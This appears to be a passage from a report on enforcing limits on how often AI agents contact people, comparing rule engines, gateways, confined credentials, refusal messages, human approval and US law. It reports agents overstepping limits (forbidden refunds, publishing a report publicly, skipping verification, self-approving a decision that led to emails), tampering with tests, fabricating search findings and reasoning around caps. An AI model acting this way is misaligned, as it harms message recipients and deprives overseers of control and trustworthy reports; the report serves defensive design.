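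The difference was larger when customers tried to get something the rules forbade. Researchers wrote 17 such tasks for each business. In one, a customer insisted on a refund to PayPal for an order paid by card. The rule against this was in the prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund anyway. It carried out the forbidden request in five of the 17 shop tasks and two of the 17 airline tasks without AGENT-C, and in none with it.

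AGENT-C refuses every call that breaks the rules as the researchers encoded them, so the 100% figures mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The completion figures are more useful to an operator, but a task counts as completed only if the agent also kept the rules, so every task in which the unchecked agent broke one counts as a failure, even if the customer got what they wanted. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many tasks the rules themselves prevent an agent from completing. It does show that an agent that has to follow the rules usually completes more tasks with AGENT-C than with the other systems, although AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B.

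AGENT-C also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without checks and 409 with AgentSpec.

Kamath and colleagues didn't test a frequency cap, but their language can express a simple one:

```
not Seq(send_email(to = a), True,
        send_email(to = b), a == b)
```

This forbids any run in which the agent emails the same address twice. The language has no operator for counting higher, and the history contains the order of calls but not their times. The history also starts empty with each run. To enforce "one a day", the shop would have to use `state()` to read Berg's count from the send record.

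AgentSpec and Progent, another rule engine, have similar difficulties with history. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), their rules typically check the current call and at most a marker set earlier in the session. Some engines can check a longer history, but only if a programmer writes extra code.

### A new set of rules for each task

Fixed rules suit an agent with one job, such as answering a shop's customers. For a general assistant, whether a tool call is appropriate depends on what the user has asked for. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a Google rule engine for which a model writes new rules at the start of each task. The model normally receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious email or web page can't influence the rules.

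The rules form a pattern of permitted calls. For example, `read_inbox . send_email` lets the agent send one email after it has read the inbox. The rules can also include conditions that refer to the results of earlier calls. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the agent has to read the list of invoices first, and can then pay only Acme and only the amount on the list.

Sapien can count an agent's actions, because the engine tracks how far the agent has got through the pattern. But each set of rules lasts for only one task, so if a morning task and an afternoon task each permit one email to Berg, she could get two emails.

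Rules like these can still prevent a lot of unwanted contact. Tiffany and colleagues mention a browsing agent that couldn't find what it was looking for, so it collected a site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Rules based on a request to find something on the web would probably not have allowed an email tool.

In tests with four models, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of 97 short tasks than agents without rules. On 20 longer tasks, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without rules. To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and asked whether any permitted series of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. For the short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, while a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%.

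On the full set of longer tasks, tested with one model, Sapien ruled out only 65% of 212 attacks, and the list of tools ruled out 32%. Most of these attacks misused tools that the agent needed for its work, for example by changing a rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. So an engine that applies its rules perfectly can still permit a third of attacks if the rules are too loose.

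Progent also has a model write rules for each task. Tiffany and colleagues explain that these rules restrict only individual calls, and that a model rewrites them after every call to account for what has happened. A cap on how often the agent sends email would then depend on the model withdrawing permission after the first email.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, an engine in which a rule for one agent can depend on what another agent did. Its developers believe it is the first engine to allow this. The shop would need a similar engine, or a shared send record, to stop two agents from both writing to Berg.

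### From plain language to code

Few operators want to write formal rules, so several companies offer to translate plain English into them. *Your AI agents, your rules* (Brodeur-Urbas, 2026) describes how this works at Gumloop, which sells tools for building agents. The operator types a rule such as "Don't allow 'delete' queries in BigQuery" (a Google database service). A model converts the rule into code, such as a search for a pattern of characters, and the code checks every tool call. Depending on the setting, a match blocks the call or only marks it for review.

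Brodeur-Urbas calls the resulting checks hard constraints and writes that no agent can "talk its way past a rule". This is fair, since the agent's justifications don't affect the check. But a model still has to interpret the rule once, when it writes the code, and a mistake then affects every call. Code that only looked for the word "delete", for example, would miss a command to "truncate" a table, which also removes all the data, and would block a harmless search for deleted accounts. Brodeur-Urbas gives no error rate for the translation, and none of his examples involves counting.

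A translator can get a frequency limit wrong in many ways. "Do not contact anyone more than once a day" could become a check that counts addresses instead of people, or emails but not text messages. Either version would run without errors and give the same answer every time, but as *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes, a deterministic check is not necessarily correct.

A policy written in English can sometimes be read in more than one way. *NOMOS* (2026) reports how often an agent without protection broke a written policy that required, among other things, confirmation from the customer. Under the more permissive reading of that requirement, 36.8% of the calls that changed data broke the policy. The stricter reading gave a different figure for the same policy and behaviour. AWS warns operators that rules in plain language must be "clear and unambiguous".

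Few studies have directly measured errors in translating policies into rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate τ-bench's shop policy into AGENT-C rules. The model added some unnecessary checks, but an agent built on Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the tasks using its rules, the same share as with the researchers' own. This is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one agent.

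Tiffany and colleagues found more problems, probably because the model had to write new rules for every task without seeing the data. One set of rules required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the user's name for a hotel that the database listed as "London Luxury". Others left out a tool that the agent needed to look something up. These errors explain many of the tasks that agents failed only under Sapien. They were easy to notice because the agent couldn't finish its work, whereas a rule that is too loose can go unnoticed until an agent does something harmful.

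A good translator should also recognise when it can't translate a rule. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that instructs its model to answer "Unsupported" if it can't express a rule with the available actions and conditions. That would be the right answer for the rule "do not pester people". A system that always produces code would have to invent a definition of pestering, and the operator might never look at it.

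Some tools that translate written instructions into policy code don't yet handle rules that depend on what the agent has already done. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) leaves rules about sequences and past actions to future work, but the tool described in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* produces rate limits and rules about order.

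The operator can catch some mistakes by testing a rule before switching it on. Gumloop can run a new rule on past tool calls and list the ones it would have blocked. This works well for finding rules that are too strict, but it can't reveal a gap that no agent has used yet. The shop should therefore also write its own test cases, such as a second message to Berg's work address or a text message after an email. *ToolGuardian* recommends having someone other than the rule's author write such cases. It also suggests deliberately damaging a rule to see whether the tests fail, since tests that still pass aren't checking it.

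### What a formal guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has complied with the rules so far, it still complies after any tool call that AGENT-C allows. The proof applies to the rules as written and the data as AGENT-C receives it. Whether it protects Berg depends on several assumptions that the proof doesn't cover.

A rule engine has to check every relevant action, as Anderson and Schneider both require. It also has to identify what each action does, which is easier when the agent uses specialised tools. *Tether* (2026) compares two versions of a rule against uploading a copied file. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the engine can identify exactly which file the agent copies. If the agent has a general command-line tool, the engine receives only the text of each command and has to approximate what the command does.

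The tools also have to work as described, as Tiffany and colleagues assume. For example, if the refund tool counts in cents, the rule that limits refunds to amounts below 500 stops every refund of $5 or more. If the tool converts the amount from another currency, the rule may allow far larger refunds than the operator intended.

AGENT-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during a check. This was reasonable for τ-bench, where only one agent was using the order records. The assumption fails for a daily limit when two workers share a send record. The proof would still be valid for each worker, but they could race and each send Berg an email.

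Finally, the history has to be accurate. Some τ-bench rules require the customer's approval before the agent changes an order. To let AGENT-C check this, the researchers gave the agent an extra tool that records an approval. If the agent calls this tool without asking the customer, the history contains a false approval, and the rule permits the change. *NOMOS* describes an engine that avoids this by taking facts only from real tool results and what the user wrote, not from the model's own claims. The shop could protect its consent rule similarly if its website recorded consent when a customer ticked the box and the agent had no tool that could change the record.

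## How limits are built to hold against an agent's reasoning

An agent can reason around a limit, even while honestly trying to help, by finding an interpretation, a justification or another route that makes a forbidden message seem allowed. Suppose the shop's agent has instructions not to email anyone more than once a day. It emails Berg in the morning, and in the afternoon her delivery date changes. The agent could conclude that a correction is part of the morning's email, or that nobody meant the rule to cover something this urgent. It could also send her a text message, which the rule doesn't mention.

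The agent's interpretations and reasons don't affect the shop's sending function, but the function can only block messages that pass through it. So an operator who wants the limit to hold also has to close the agent's other routes for sending messages.

### One exit for all outgoing messages

The shop can send every email, text message and public post through a single gateway, and take away any other tool that reaches outsiders.

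Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident that illustrates the need for such limits. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, an agent at the company tried to complete its task by publishing the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

Swink AgentShore is a program that manages AI programmers on GitHub. According to Swink AgentShore's *YOLO by design*, everything its agents write to GitHub goes through one adapter, which attaches an idempotency key and keeps an audit record. The agents can open, edit and close issues without asking anyone, and none of the hard limits on Swink's list restricts how often they contact the same person. The operator could enforce such a limit in the adapter, but would have to add it.

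New tools can also give an agent ways around a limit. Meibel, which sells a platform for building agents, lets operators write "execution policies" that its servers enforce. A policy can apply to every tool from one supplier, including any added later. But a restriction on a particular input affects only tools that have an input with that name. If the shop restricts "to" and a new tool's equivalent input is named "recipient", the restriction doesn't apply. It is safer to give the agent a short list of permitted tools and add new ones only after someone has checked them.

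The operator can test the exit before the agent starts. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 programming agents under restrictions on network access, files and administrator privileges. Before each run, software tried forbidden operations to make sure they failed and permitted ones to make sure they worked. If a test went wrong, the agent didn't start. The shop could do the same by repeating its two-message test through every channel.

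Limiting the agent to a single gateway makes it less useful. Without a browser, for example, it can't look up a parcel on the courier's website. Programmers also have to connect each new channel to the gateway, and when the gateway fails, no messages go out.

### Credentials that the agent never holds

Taking away an agent's email tool doesn't help much if the agent can still log in to the mail service some other way. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes credential confinement, in which only the adapter that performs the check holds the password or key for the action.

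Agents have separated approving a change from having the access to make it. The person who approved a change on GitHub typically also held the login that carried it out, so the change couldn't happen without them. Now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change somewhere else, and the agent can go ahead without the review. Programming agents often run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an operator has to deliberately confine them.

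If the credentials are confined, someone who took control of the agent could stop messages from going out but couldn't forge an approval or get past the adapter. But the operator has to maintain the adapter and protect it, because anyone who controls it can send whatever they like. The shop also has to search the agent's files and settings for old copies of the key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design by replaying records of past code reviews, translations and writing assistance. The test suggests that others could build the design, but it doesn't measure how well it would hold up in a running system.

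### Rules and counts outside the agent's reach

The agent also mustn't be able to change anything the check relies on. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule engine that takes its facts from the business's database and a record of earlier events. The agent submits ordinary tool calls and can't write rules or records of approval, so claiming that a customer has agreed to something has no effect on the check.

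In tests on simulated customer service tasks with five Qwen models, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed data in ways the formal rules forbade when they ran without the engine, and none when they ran with it.

Meibel lets an operator set limits for an agent and further limits for a single session. Session limits can only tighten the agent's limits, so the program that starts the shop's afternoon run can't loosen what the shop has set. If the two sets contradict each other, every call to the affected tool fails.

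All agents and channels also have to share the send record. Telbox, a service whose agents handle a user's messages, calendar and email, gives each agent a separate limit on sending replies, which doesn't cap the total number of replies one person gets.

These protections prevent the agent from correcting mistakes. If the send record wrongly shows that Berg was sent a message today, the agent can report the error, but a member of staff has to fix it.

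### No input for exceptions

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a check as a function of three things:

```
check(tool name, inputs, state of the database) -> allow or reject
```

*Reason Less, Verify More* runs these checks in ordinary code, without calling a model, so the agent has no way to argue for an exception. The shop's sending function works the same way. If a programmer added an "urgent" input that lifted the limit, the agent would decide when the limit applied, and the limit would be a written policy again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case. When a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification.

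Meibel checks a restricted input only if the agent supplies a value for it, so a call that omits the input goes ahead. The shop should make the recipient a required input and have its own code fill in any other value that affects the limit.

Even a check that uses a second model can exclude the agent's arguments. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tools' results, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

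The version Anthropic chose still missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overstepping. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Hiding the agent's arguments therefore removes one source of error, but the model still has to interpret what the user wanted.

Because the limit has no exceptions, even a warning about a dangerous product has to wait if Berg has already received a discount code that day.

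### What a refusal should tell the agent

When the shop's function refuses a message, it could return this:

```
Refused: this customer has already had a message today.
The limit covers email and text messages together.
Next message possible: 7 October, 00:00, customer's time.
You can save this task for tomorrow or pass it to staff.
Do not try to reach the customer another way.
```

The agent learns the rule from the refusal and has a permitted next step. In a similar airline example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), the agent learns from the refusal why it can't cancel a cheap ticket, and it can then offer to transfer the customer to a person.

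Some designers tell the agent less about why a call failed. Meibel returns a generic error that doesn't identify the limit the call broke, although it describes the limits to the agent beforehand. *KAIJU* (2026) argues that an agent that learns why a call failed can rephrase it or probe for the boundary. This is a good argument for a check that searches for certain words or judges tone, because new wording might change the result, but a weak one for a daily limit, where wording makes no difference.

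Explaining a refusal seems to help agents a little. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Agents recovered 48 actions after refusals with explanations, compared with 34 after bare refusals. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but for the largest of the five models it fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each agent tried each task only once per condition, so small differences could be due to chance.

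*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested search tools that refused to return results when they had nothing relevant. Two agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time when the tool explained its refusal and 79.5% when it didn't. A third, Search-R1, almost never declined. It searched more after a refusal, and in 72% of its wrong answers it reported a finding it had never seen. An agent that does this in a shop might tell Berg's next contact that she has been informed when she hasn't.

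A clear explanation can also have no effect. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), a refusal listed exactly which fields were missing from a request, but one model sent the same faulty request four times and another tried four different faulty versions. Changing what the server accepted worked better than rewording its refusals. For the shop, that would mean accepting an address with a stray space instead of refusing it and explaining why.

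A rule that requires a step before an action must also leave the agent able to take that step. One rule that *NOMOS* generated blocked the customer lookup tools until the agent had confirmed the customer's identity, but the agent needed those tools to confirm it. The same mistake occurred in 4 of 53 candidate rules for a shop, and a repair step corrected it.

### What agents do after a refusal

Fatmi claims in *Models Self-Censor When Policy Gates Exist* that agents quickly stop attempting actions that always fail. He writes that customer support agents stopped suggesting large refunds within hours of getting a hard limit. Fatmi is building a product that enforces such limits, and he gives no data. His explanation is plausible within a single run, where the agent can read that its earlier attempts were refused. An agent starting a new run may not have that information and may try the same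 action again.

In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, agents often kept trying after they were blocked. Under the strictest restrictions, they ran into at least one block in a third of runs. An agent that hit the network restriction was refused 10.5 times on average. On tasks that still had a permitted solution, restrictions barely changed the share of runs in which agents stopped early (2.4% without restrictions and 2.7% with them). The agents had no warning of the restrictions and received only ordinary system errors, so clearer refusal messages might have reduced the repetition.

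It isn't always bad for an agent to keep trying after it is blocked. Davidovich and colleagues closely examined one agent's work on two tasks and found that it mostly looked for permitted ways to build what it needed. Looking for another way helps a programmer whose usual download site is blocked, but it is a problem when the agent is refused permission to send an email and sends a text message instead.

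*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports the same difficulty in its interviews with software practitioners. One person refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent continued with another approach. The person couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary they had tried to set. The paper recommends that vendors let users distinguish between forbidding one action and forbidding a whole way of solving the problem. The last line of the shop's refusal states this distinction, and the shared count enforces it.

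Giving an agent a way to ask for help can make a large difference. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models programming tasks and introduced faults, such as files that the agent couldn't edit. Some faults needed outside help. The agents had enough evidence to recognise this after about seven or eight steps, but they often carried on, and some tried to gain extra access or tampered with tests. The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it:

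| After the agent had enough evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used all 80 permitted steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The benefit depended on the model. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that needed outside help. The tool also led to a few unnecessary requests, including ten in which the agent gave up on a temporary fault without making any repair. The runs involved programming faults, so the figures don't predict how often an agent would evade a limit on messages, but they support giving the shop's agent an easy way to pass a refused message to staff.

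Chen and colleagues also found that 35.7% of the requests for help didn't fully describe what the agent had already done. The shop's form should therefore have fields for what Berg already knows and what she still needs to hear.

Pressure to finish a task can make agents more likely to bypass restrictions. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents with instructions to complete their work and automatic prompts to continue when they stopped. In one set of tests, this raised the rate at which they bypassed restrictions by 22.3 percentage points. Half of the added violations came before the first prompt to continue, so the initial instructions mattered too. The shop shouldn't tell its agent to keep going until every customer has received a message, or automatically send "continue" after a refusal.

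The operator should also set the number of refusals after which someone investigates. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and brings in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, the run ends. The shop could alert staff after three refusals for the same customer on the same day, counted across all runs. An alert based only on the total would go off constantly on busy days, and staff would soon ignore it.

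### Approval by someone other than the agent

An operator can let a person approve messages, but the approval needs the same protection as the send record. Otherwise the agent can supply the approval itself.

In *My AI agent auto-approved its own decision, then another agent executed it*, Grove (2026) reports such a case from the startup that runs on AI agents. An agent named Rocky, the "Chief of Staff", found a pending decision to ask three clinics for testimonials. Rocky should have asked the owner and waited, but it approved the decision itself during a scheduled run. Another agent, Mariano, then sent four emails from the company's address, and the owner found out afterwards.

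Like the newsletter's other stories, this one is self-reported and no person reviewed it. If it is accurate, Rocky was instructed to get approval, but its general instructions were to act without asking permission, and it followed those.

The startup changed its email tool to require approval before sending from the owner's accounts. Grove doesn't explain how the tool recognises a genuine approval. If it only looked for a decision marked "approved", Rocky's decision would have passed. The new rule protects the owner's name but does little for the people who receive the messages, because some agents can still email strangers from their own addresses. The newsletter praises one agent for sending more than 240 unsolicited emails that way.

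Swink AgentShore doesn't let the author of a code change review it, and even a human can't override this rule. But the reviewer can be another agent. For messages to outsiders, a person should give approval through an account that none of the agents can use. The shop could have staff log in to a separate approval page and keep their passwords off the agent's computer.

The software must also prevent messages from skipping approval. Telbox's *Authority & autonomy (the leash)* describes four levels of permission, from forbidden to automatic within limits. For tools that affect the outside world, Telbox rules out automatic use before it consults the user's settings. For example, an agent can never order a taxi without confirmation, even if the user has granted it full permission. But one passage lists sending email among the actions that always need confirmation, while another describes settings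 that allow automatic email to approved domains. An operator should test which is correct. Telbox, Meibel and Swink are all describing their own products and don't include test results.

An approval should cover one exact message. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, a log entry showing only that Alice approved something doesn't identify what she approved. In their design, the record identifies the exact content, and any later change invalidates the approval. If the reviewer edits the content, the approval covers the edited version. So if staff approve an apology to Berg and the agent then adds a discount offer, the gateway blocks the changed message.

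The approval should also work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that turns each approval into a signed permission for one execution. The permission becomes invalid if the target or the relevant data changes. The software claims the permission before doing anything irreversible, so two workers can't both use the same approval to email Berg.

In an example from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking failed because of badly formatted data. The agent tried again without asking, and the rule engine blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The rule is strict because an agent's second attempt may differ from what the customer agreed to. Bindschaedler and colleagues, by contrast, let the adapter retry after a failure, using an idempotency key derived from the approval record. The shop can combine these approaches by letting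 the gateway resend the stored message under the same approval and requiring a new approval for any new text from the agent.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't help if the person approves everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission. In its study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a programming session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic was promoting its automatic check as an alternative, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason not to ask staff to approve every message.

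The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The shop might therefore get better decisions by showing staff a whole batch of messages and its purpose once a day. To ensure that the approval covers only those messages, the gateway should record each message's exact text and recipient, and refuse any message that the agent changes or adds later.

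## Choosing the number, allowing exceptions, and what a limit cannot judge

Even if perfectly enforced, the shop's cap of one message per person per day allows the agent to write to Berg 365 times a year. If the shop has 10,000 customers, the cap allows 10,000 messages a day, or 3.65 million a year.

A cap of one email per person per day might not have blocked any of the emails in the AI Village's campaigns. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Nobody appears to have published how many different people they wrote to, but if each email had a different recipient, the cap would have allowed them all. Even 22 recipients could have been enough, because one email a day to each of them for 14 days adds up to 308. Rob Pike got a single thank-you email, so the cap wouldn't have protected him.

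### Limits for what the daily cap lets through

| What the daily cap allows | Limit that prevents it | Example for the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A message every day, all year | A longer window | Three messages in any 30 days, which is at most 39 a year |
| A message to every customer on the same day | A total cap | 200 messages a day from all agents together |
| A first message to a stranger | Consent | Messages only to people who have ordered something or signed up |
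| More messages after someone objects | A permanent stop list | No agent writes to anyone who has asked the shop to stop |

The shop needs both the window and the total cap. Over 30 days, the window alone would allow 30,000 messages to 10,000 customers, while the total cap allows 6,000. But without the window, Berg could receive 30 of those 6,000.

The shop can start by setting the total according to how many messages it has good reason to send. If about 120 parcels run late on an ordinary day, a cap of 200 leaves some room. The shop should also consider how many people a faulty message could reach before anyone notices. If staff check outgoing mail once an hour and the agent can send all 200 messages in a minute, the faulty message could reach 200 people. Adding a cap of 25 messages an hour reduces that to 25.

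A cap on total messages works badly on unusual days. When a storm delays 2,000 parcels, the cap holds back messages that customers want, so staff need a way to raise it that the agent can't use. Promotions can also use up the cap before noon, so the shop could reserve 150 of the 200 messages for orders.

Requiring consent would have stopped both the email to Pike and the Village's emails to charities. It also rules out some first messages that people would welcome, such as a warning to a stranger that their website is leaking customer data, so a person would have to send those.

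### Numbers from US law

US law puts a number on phone calls from debt collectors. The rule is part of Regulation F, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It doesn't apply to a shop writing to its customers, but it deals with many of the same questions. Under CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, the law presumes that a collector's calls are not too frequent if the collector avoids both of these:

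- calling a person more than seven times in seven consecutive days about a particular debt
- calling within seven days of a phone conversation about that debt, counting the day of the conversation as the first

A presumption is a starting assumption that evidence can overturn. Suppose a collector calls once on Wednesday and six times on Friday. The seven calls are within the number, but making six in one day may count as evidence of harassment, and so may calling after the person had asked the collector to stop. Evidence can also help a collector who has gone over the number, for example by showing that the law required the extra call.

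The choice of unit matters as much as the number. Because the limit applies to each debt separately, a collector pursuing one person for three debts can make 21 unanswered calls in a week and still have the presumption in its favour. A shop that allowed one message per order per day could likewise send three messages a day to a customer with three orders.

The numerical limit covers only phone calls, which a program can count. The general ban on harassment covers every channel, and a program can't apply it. In one of the CFPB's examples, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week, which is within the limit, and also sends several unsolicited emails. The example assumes that the emails alone would be lawful, but the combined effect is still likely to be harassment.

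Seven a week is the point at which the law starts to presume that a debt collector is harassing someone. That doesn't make it a good limit for a shop contacting a customer such as Berg.

The CAN-SPAM Act is the main US law on commercial email. The FTC, which enforces it, lists the Act's main requirements in a guide for businesses, and none of them limits how often a business may write. Instead, recipients can opt out, and the sender has ten business days to comply. The sender can't charge a fee for opting out or make people do more than reply to an email or visit a single web page. If the shop wrote to Berg every day and used the whole period, she could get about 14 more messages after opting out. An agent doesn't need that grace period, since the shop's software can check the stop list before every message.

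The Act doesn't require consent in advance, and according to another FTC page, the Act doesn't apply to non-commercial bulk email. The Village's thank-you emails advertised nothing for sale, so the Act probably didn't cover them.

Regulation F is more useful as a model for the stop list. A person can rule out one medium, such as phone calls, or a single address or number, and the collector may ask them to clarify what they meant. If the person opts out of electronic messages, the collector may send one confirmation. If they later get in touch through a medium they had ruled out, it may reply there once. The shop could follow the same pattern. If Berg texts "stop", the software would block everything until she clarifies whether she meant only texts. If she later texts a question, it would allow one answer.

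A legal duty doesn't stop a message from going out. A company that breaks the CAN-SPAM Act risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per email, even if it hired another company to send the emails. The security company Adaptive Security writes that the FTC fined the camera maker Verkada $2.95 million in August 2024, the largest penalty in the Act's history. The fine came long after people had received the emails. Fines give companies a reason to build a limit, but they don't block messages as a limit does.

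The law can also be more flexible because of this difference in timing. A court reviews a series of calls after they have been made, so it can consider their pattern and the caller's intent. The shop's sending function has to allow or block each message before it leaves, based on an address, a date and the send record, so it needs a fixed number that no evidence can override.

### Messages that cannot wait

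A fraud alert is much less useful if it arrives a day late, and a password reset delayed that long is useless. Operators therefore often exempt transactional mail from the limit, meaning messages about something the recipient has already bought or requested.

To decide which kinds of message to exempt, the shop can compare what the cap spares Berg with what she loses by it. The cap only postpones a useful message, so she loses only what she would have gained by getting it today instead of tomorrow. Call that gain b, and let c be the harm an unwanted message does her. If a share p of the messages of some kind are useful, exempting that kind helps her on balance when pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p > c / (b + c).

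For a discount code, b might be a quarter of c, so an exemption is worthwhile only if at least 80% of the codes are welcome. For a fraud alert, b might be 20 times c, so an exemption is worthwhile even if only 5% of the alerts are real. These values are guesses, but the two cases differ so much that the guesses can be far off without changing the answer.

Senders can also create false urgency. The CFPB compares two calls that a collector makes sooner than the limit allows. In the first, the collector warns someone that a payment has failed and that the creditor will charge a late fee after the next day. This can count in the collector's favour because time is short and the collector doesn't control the fee. In the second, the collector offers a "one-time only" discount that supposedly ends the next day, although it could offer the same discount all month. This doesn't count in the collector's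 favour because the collector invented the deadline. By the same test, the shop shouldn't exempt a discount code from the limit just because the code expires at midnight, since the shop set that deadline itself.

#### Who decides that a message is exempt

If the agent labels its own messages "transactional", the limit becomes a written policy again, just as it would with an "urgent" input. The agent can mislabel a message without being dishonest, for example by treating a discount code for a customer with a late parcel as part of the service.

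A subject line also isn't enough to tell whether an email is transactional or commercial. The FTC gives two sample emails with the subject "Your Account Statement". It considers the first most likely transactional, since that email begins with a shipment and a payment due and ends with a line about new products. The second begins with a sale and mentions the customer's order only at the end, so it is most likely commercial. The test depends on how a reasonable recipient would read the email, which a program can't judge reliably.

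The shop can avoid the problem by exempting fixed templates instead of a category. Staff write the text in advance, the software fills in details such as the order number from the shop's own records, and it sends the message only if those records show that the event took place:

```
password reset    if the customer requested one in the last 15 minutes
fraud alert       if the payment system has flagged the customer's card
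product recall    if staff have listed the product and the customer bought it

each event allows one message
no customer gets more than five exempt messages a day
```

The agent can ask for a template, but it can't change the wording or create the event. The last line is there because someone could repeatedly request password resets to annoy Berg. Regulation F shows how an exemption without its own numerical limit can go wrong. If a person agrees to more calls, those calls don't count toward the limit for up to seven days or until the next conversation. In one official example, the collector makes eight unanswered calls in three days without losing the presumption of compliance.

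In the email industry, emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* takes the stricter view that an email is almost certainly spam if nobody made "a human-level decision" to send it. Templates also partly meet this standard, because a person does make that decision, though only once for a whole class of cases.

Templates don't help with a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose a courier has taken Berg's parcel to her old address, and she can redirect it only until 5 p.m. The agent could write to her, but it has already used the daily slot. The shop can let a member of staff approve the extra message. Approval handles unforeseen cases better than any list, but it needs someone on duty, and people who approve too many requests stop reading them. At two minutes each, 40 requests a day take 80 minutes of staff time.

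A mistake in a template reaches everyone who gets it, while a tired reviewer's mistake affects one customer. But the shop can test a template before using it, and no test can rule out a reviewer's mistake. The shop would do best to write templates for whatever is common or can't wait for a reviewer, and leave the rest to staff. If staff keep approving the same kind of request, the shop should write a template for it.

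Exempt messages should still go into the send record. When the shop sends Berg a fraud alert, the software reserves her slot for the day if it is free, and sends the alert either way. A discount code then has to wait until the next day, and so does an ordinary delay notice, unless the shop makes that a template too.

### Rules or judgement

A cap will sometimes produce a result that is clearly wrong. Companies that train models have argued about this problem in their documents, but mostly in terms of how a model should behave rather than what software should block.

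Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes guiding a model either with clear rules and procedures or by developing good judgement and sound values that it can apply in context. Rules make behaviour more transparent and predictable in advance, and make violations easier to identify. Anthropic still mostly chooses judgement, because rules may not anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed too rigidly. It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement instead of a checklist. Anthropic also wants the model to cope with new situations, which requires broad principles.

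Anthropic keeps fixed lines for a few especially high-stakes behaviours, where it wants the model to be predictable and easy to test. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes another reason from the constitution, the worry that "our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". As thezvi puts it, a model that fully understood how to do the right thing wouldn't need other rules, so the rules are safeguards in case the model lacks that understanding.

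Anthropic also explains its hard constraints to the model, hoping it will agree with them. An ITPro columnist, in *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, reads this as an invitation to debate and doubts that the constitution will make Claude's output safe or even predictable. That worry is fair for a limit that depends on the model's agreement, but it doesn't apply to the shop's sending function.

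OpenAI's guidance has relied more on explicit boundaries. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents in September 2025, one about scope and one about side effects. It compared the agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the user and the model agree on which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it has to stop and ask. The model must stay within that scope, and "No exceptions apply", even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. If the model needs a wider scope, it has to ask for one. Within the scope, it should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. The listed side effects include sending emails. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model can give advice but must never message the colleague on its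 own initiative.

All of this still depends on the model complying, so it is written policy as this report uses the term. But OpenAI also recommends recording the scope in a semi-structured form, with fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. The form could easily include a field for messages per recipient.

OpenAI has since revised the document, according to a notice dated 29 October 2026 in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements. The new version groups its guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and clarifies how the model should use judgement in unfamiliar situations. It also revises the guidance on side effects, but the notice doesn't describe that change, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

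In the 2025 version, the user and the model agree on the scope without the recipient. OpenAI asks the model to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to "non-users", but it defines a bad surprise as an outcome the *user* might not have intended. In the AI Village case, for example, staff had asked for random acts of kindness, so a thank-you email to Pike was arguably within scope even though nobody had asked Pike.

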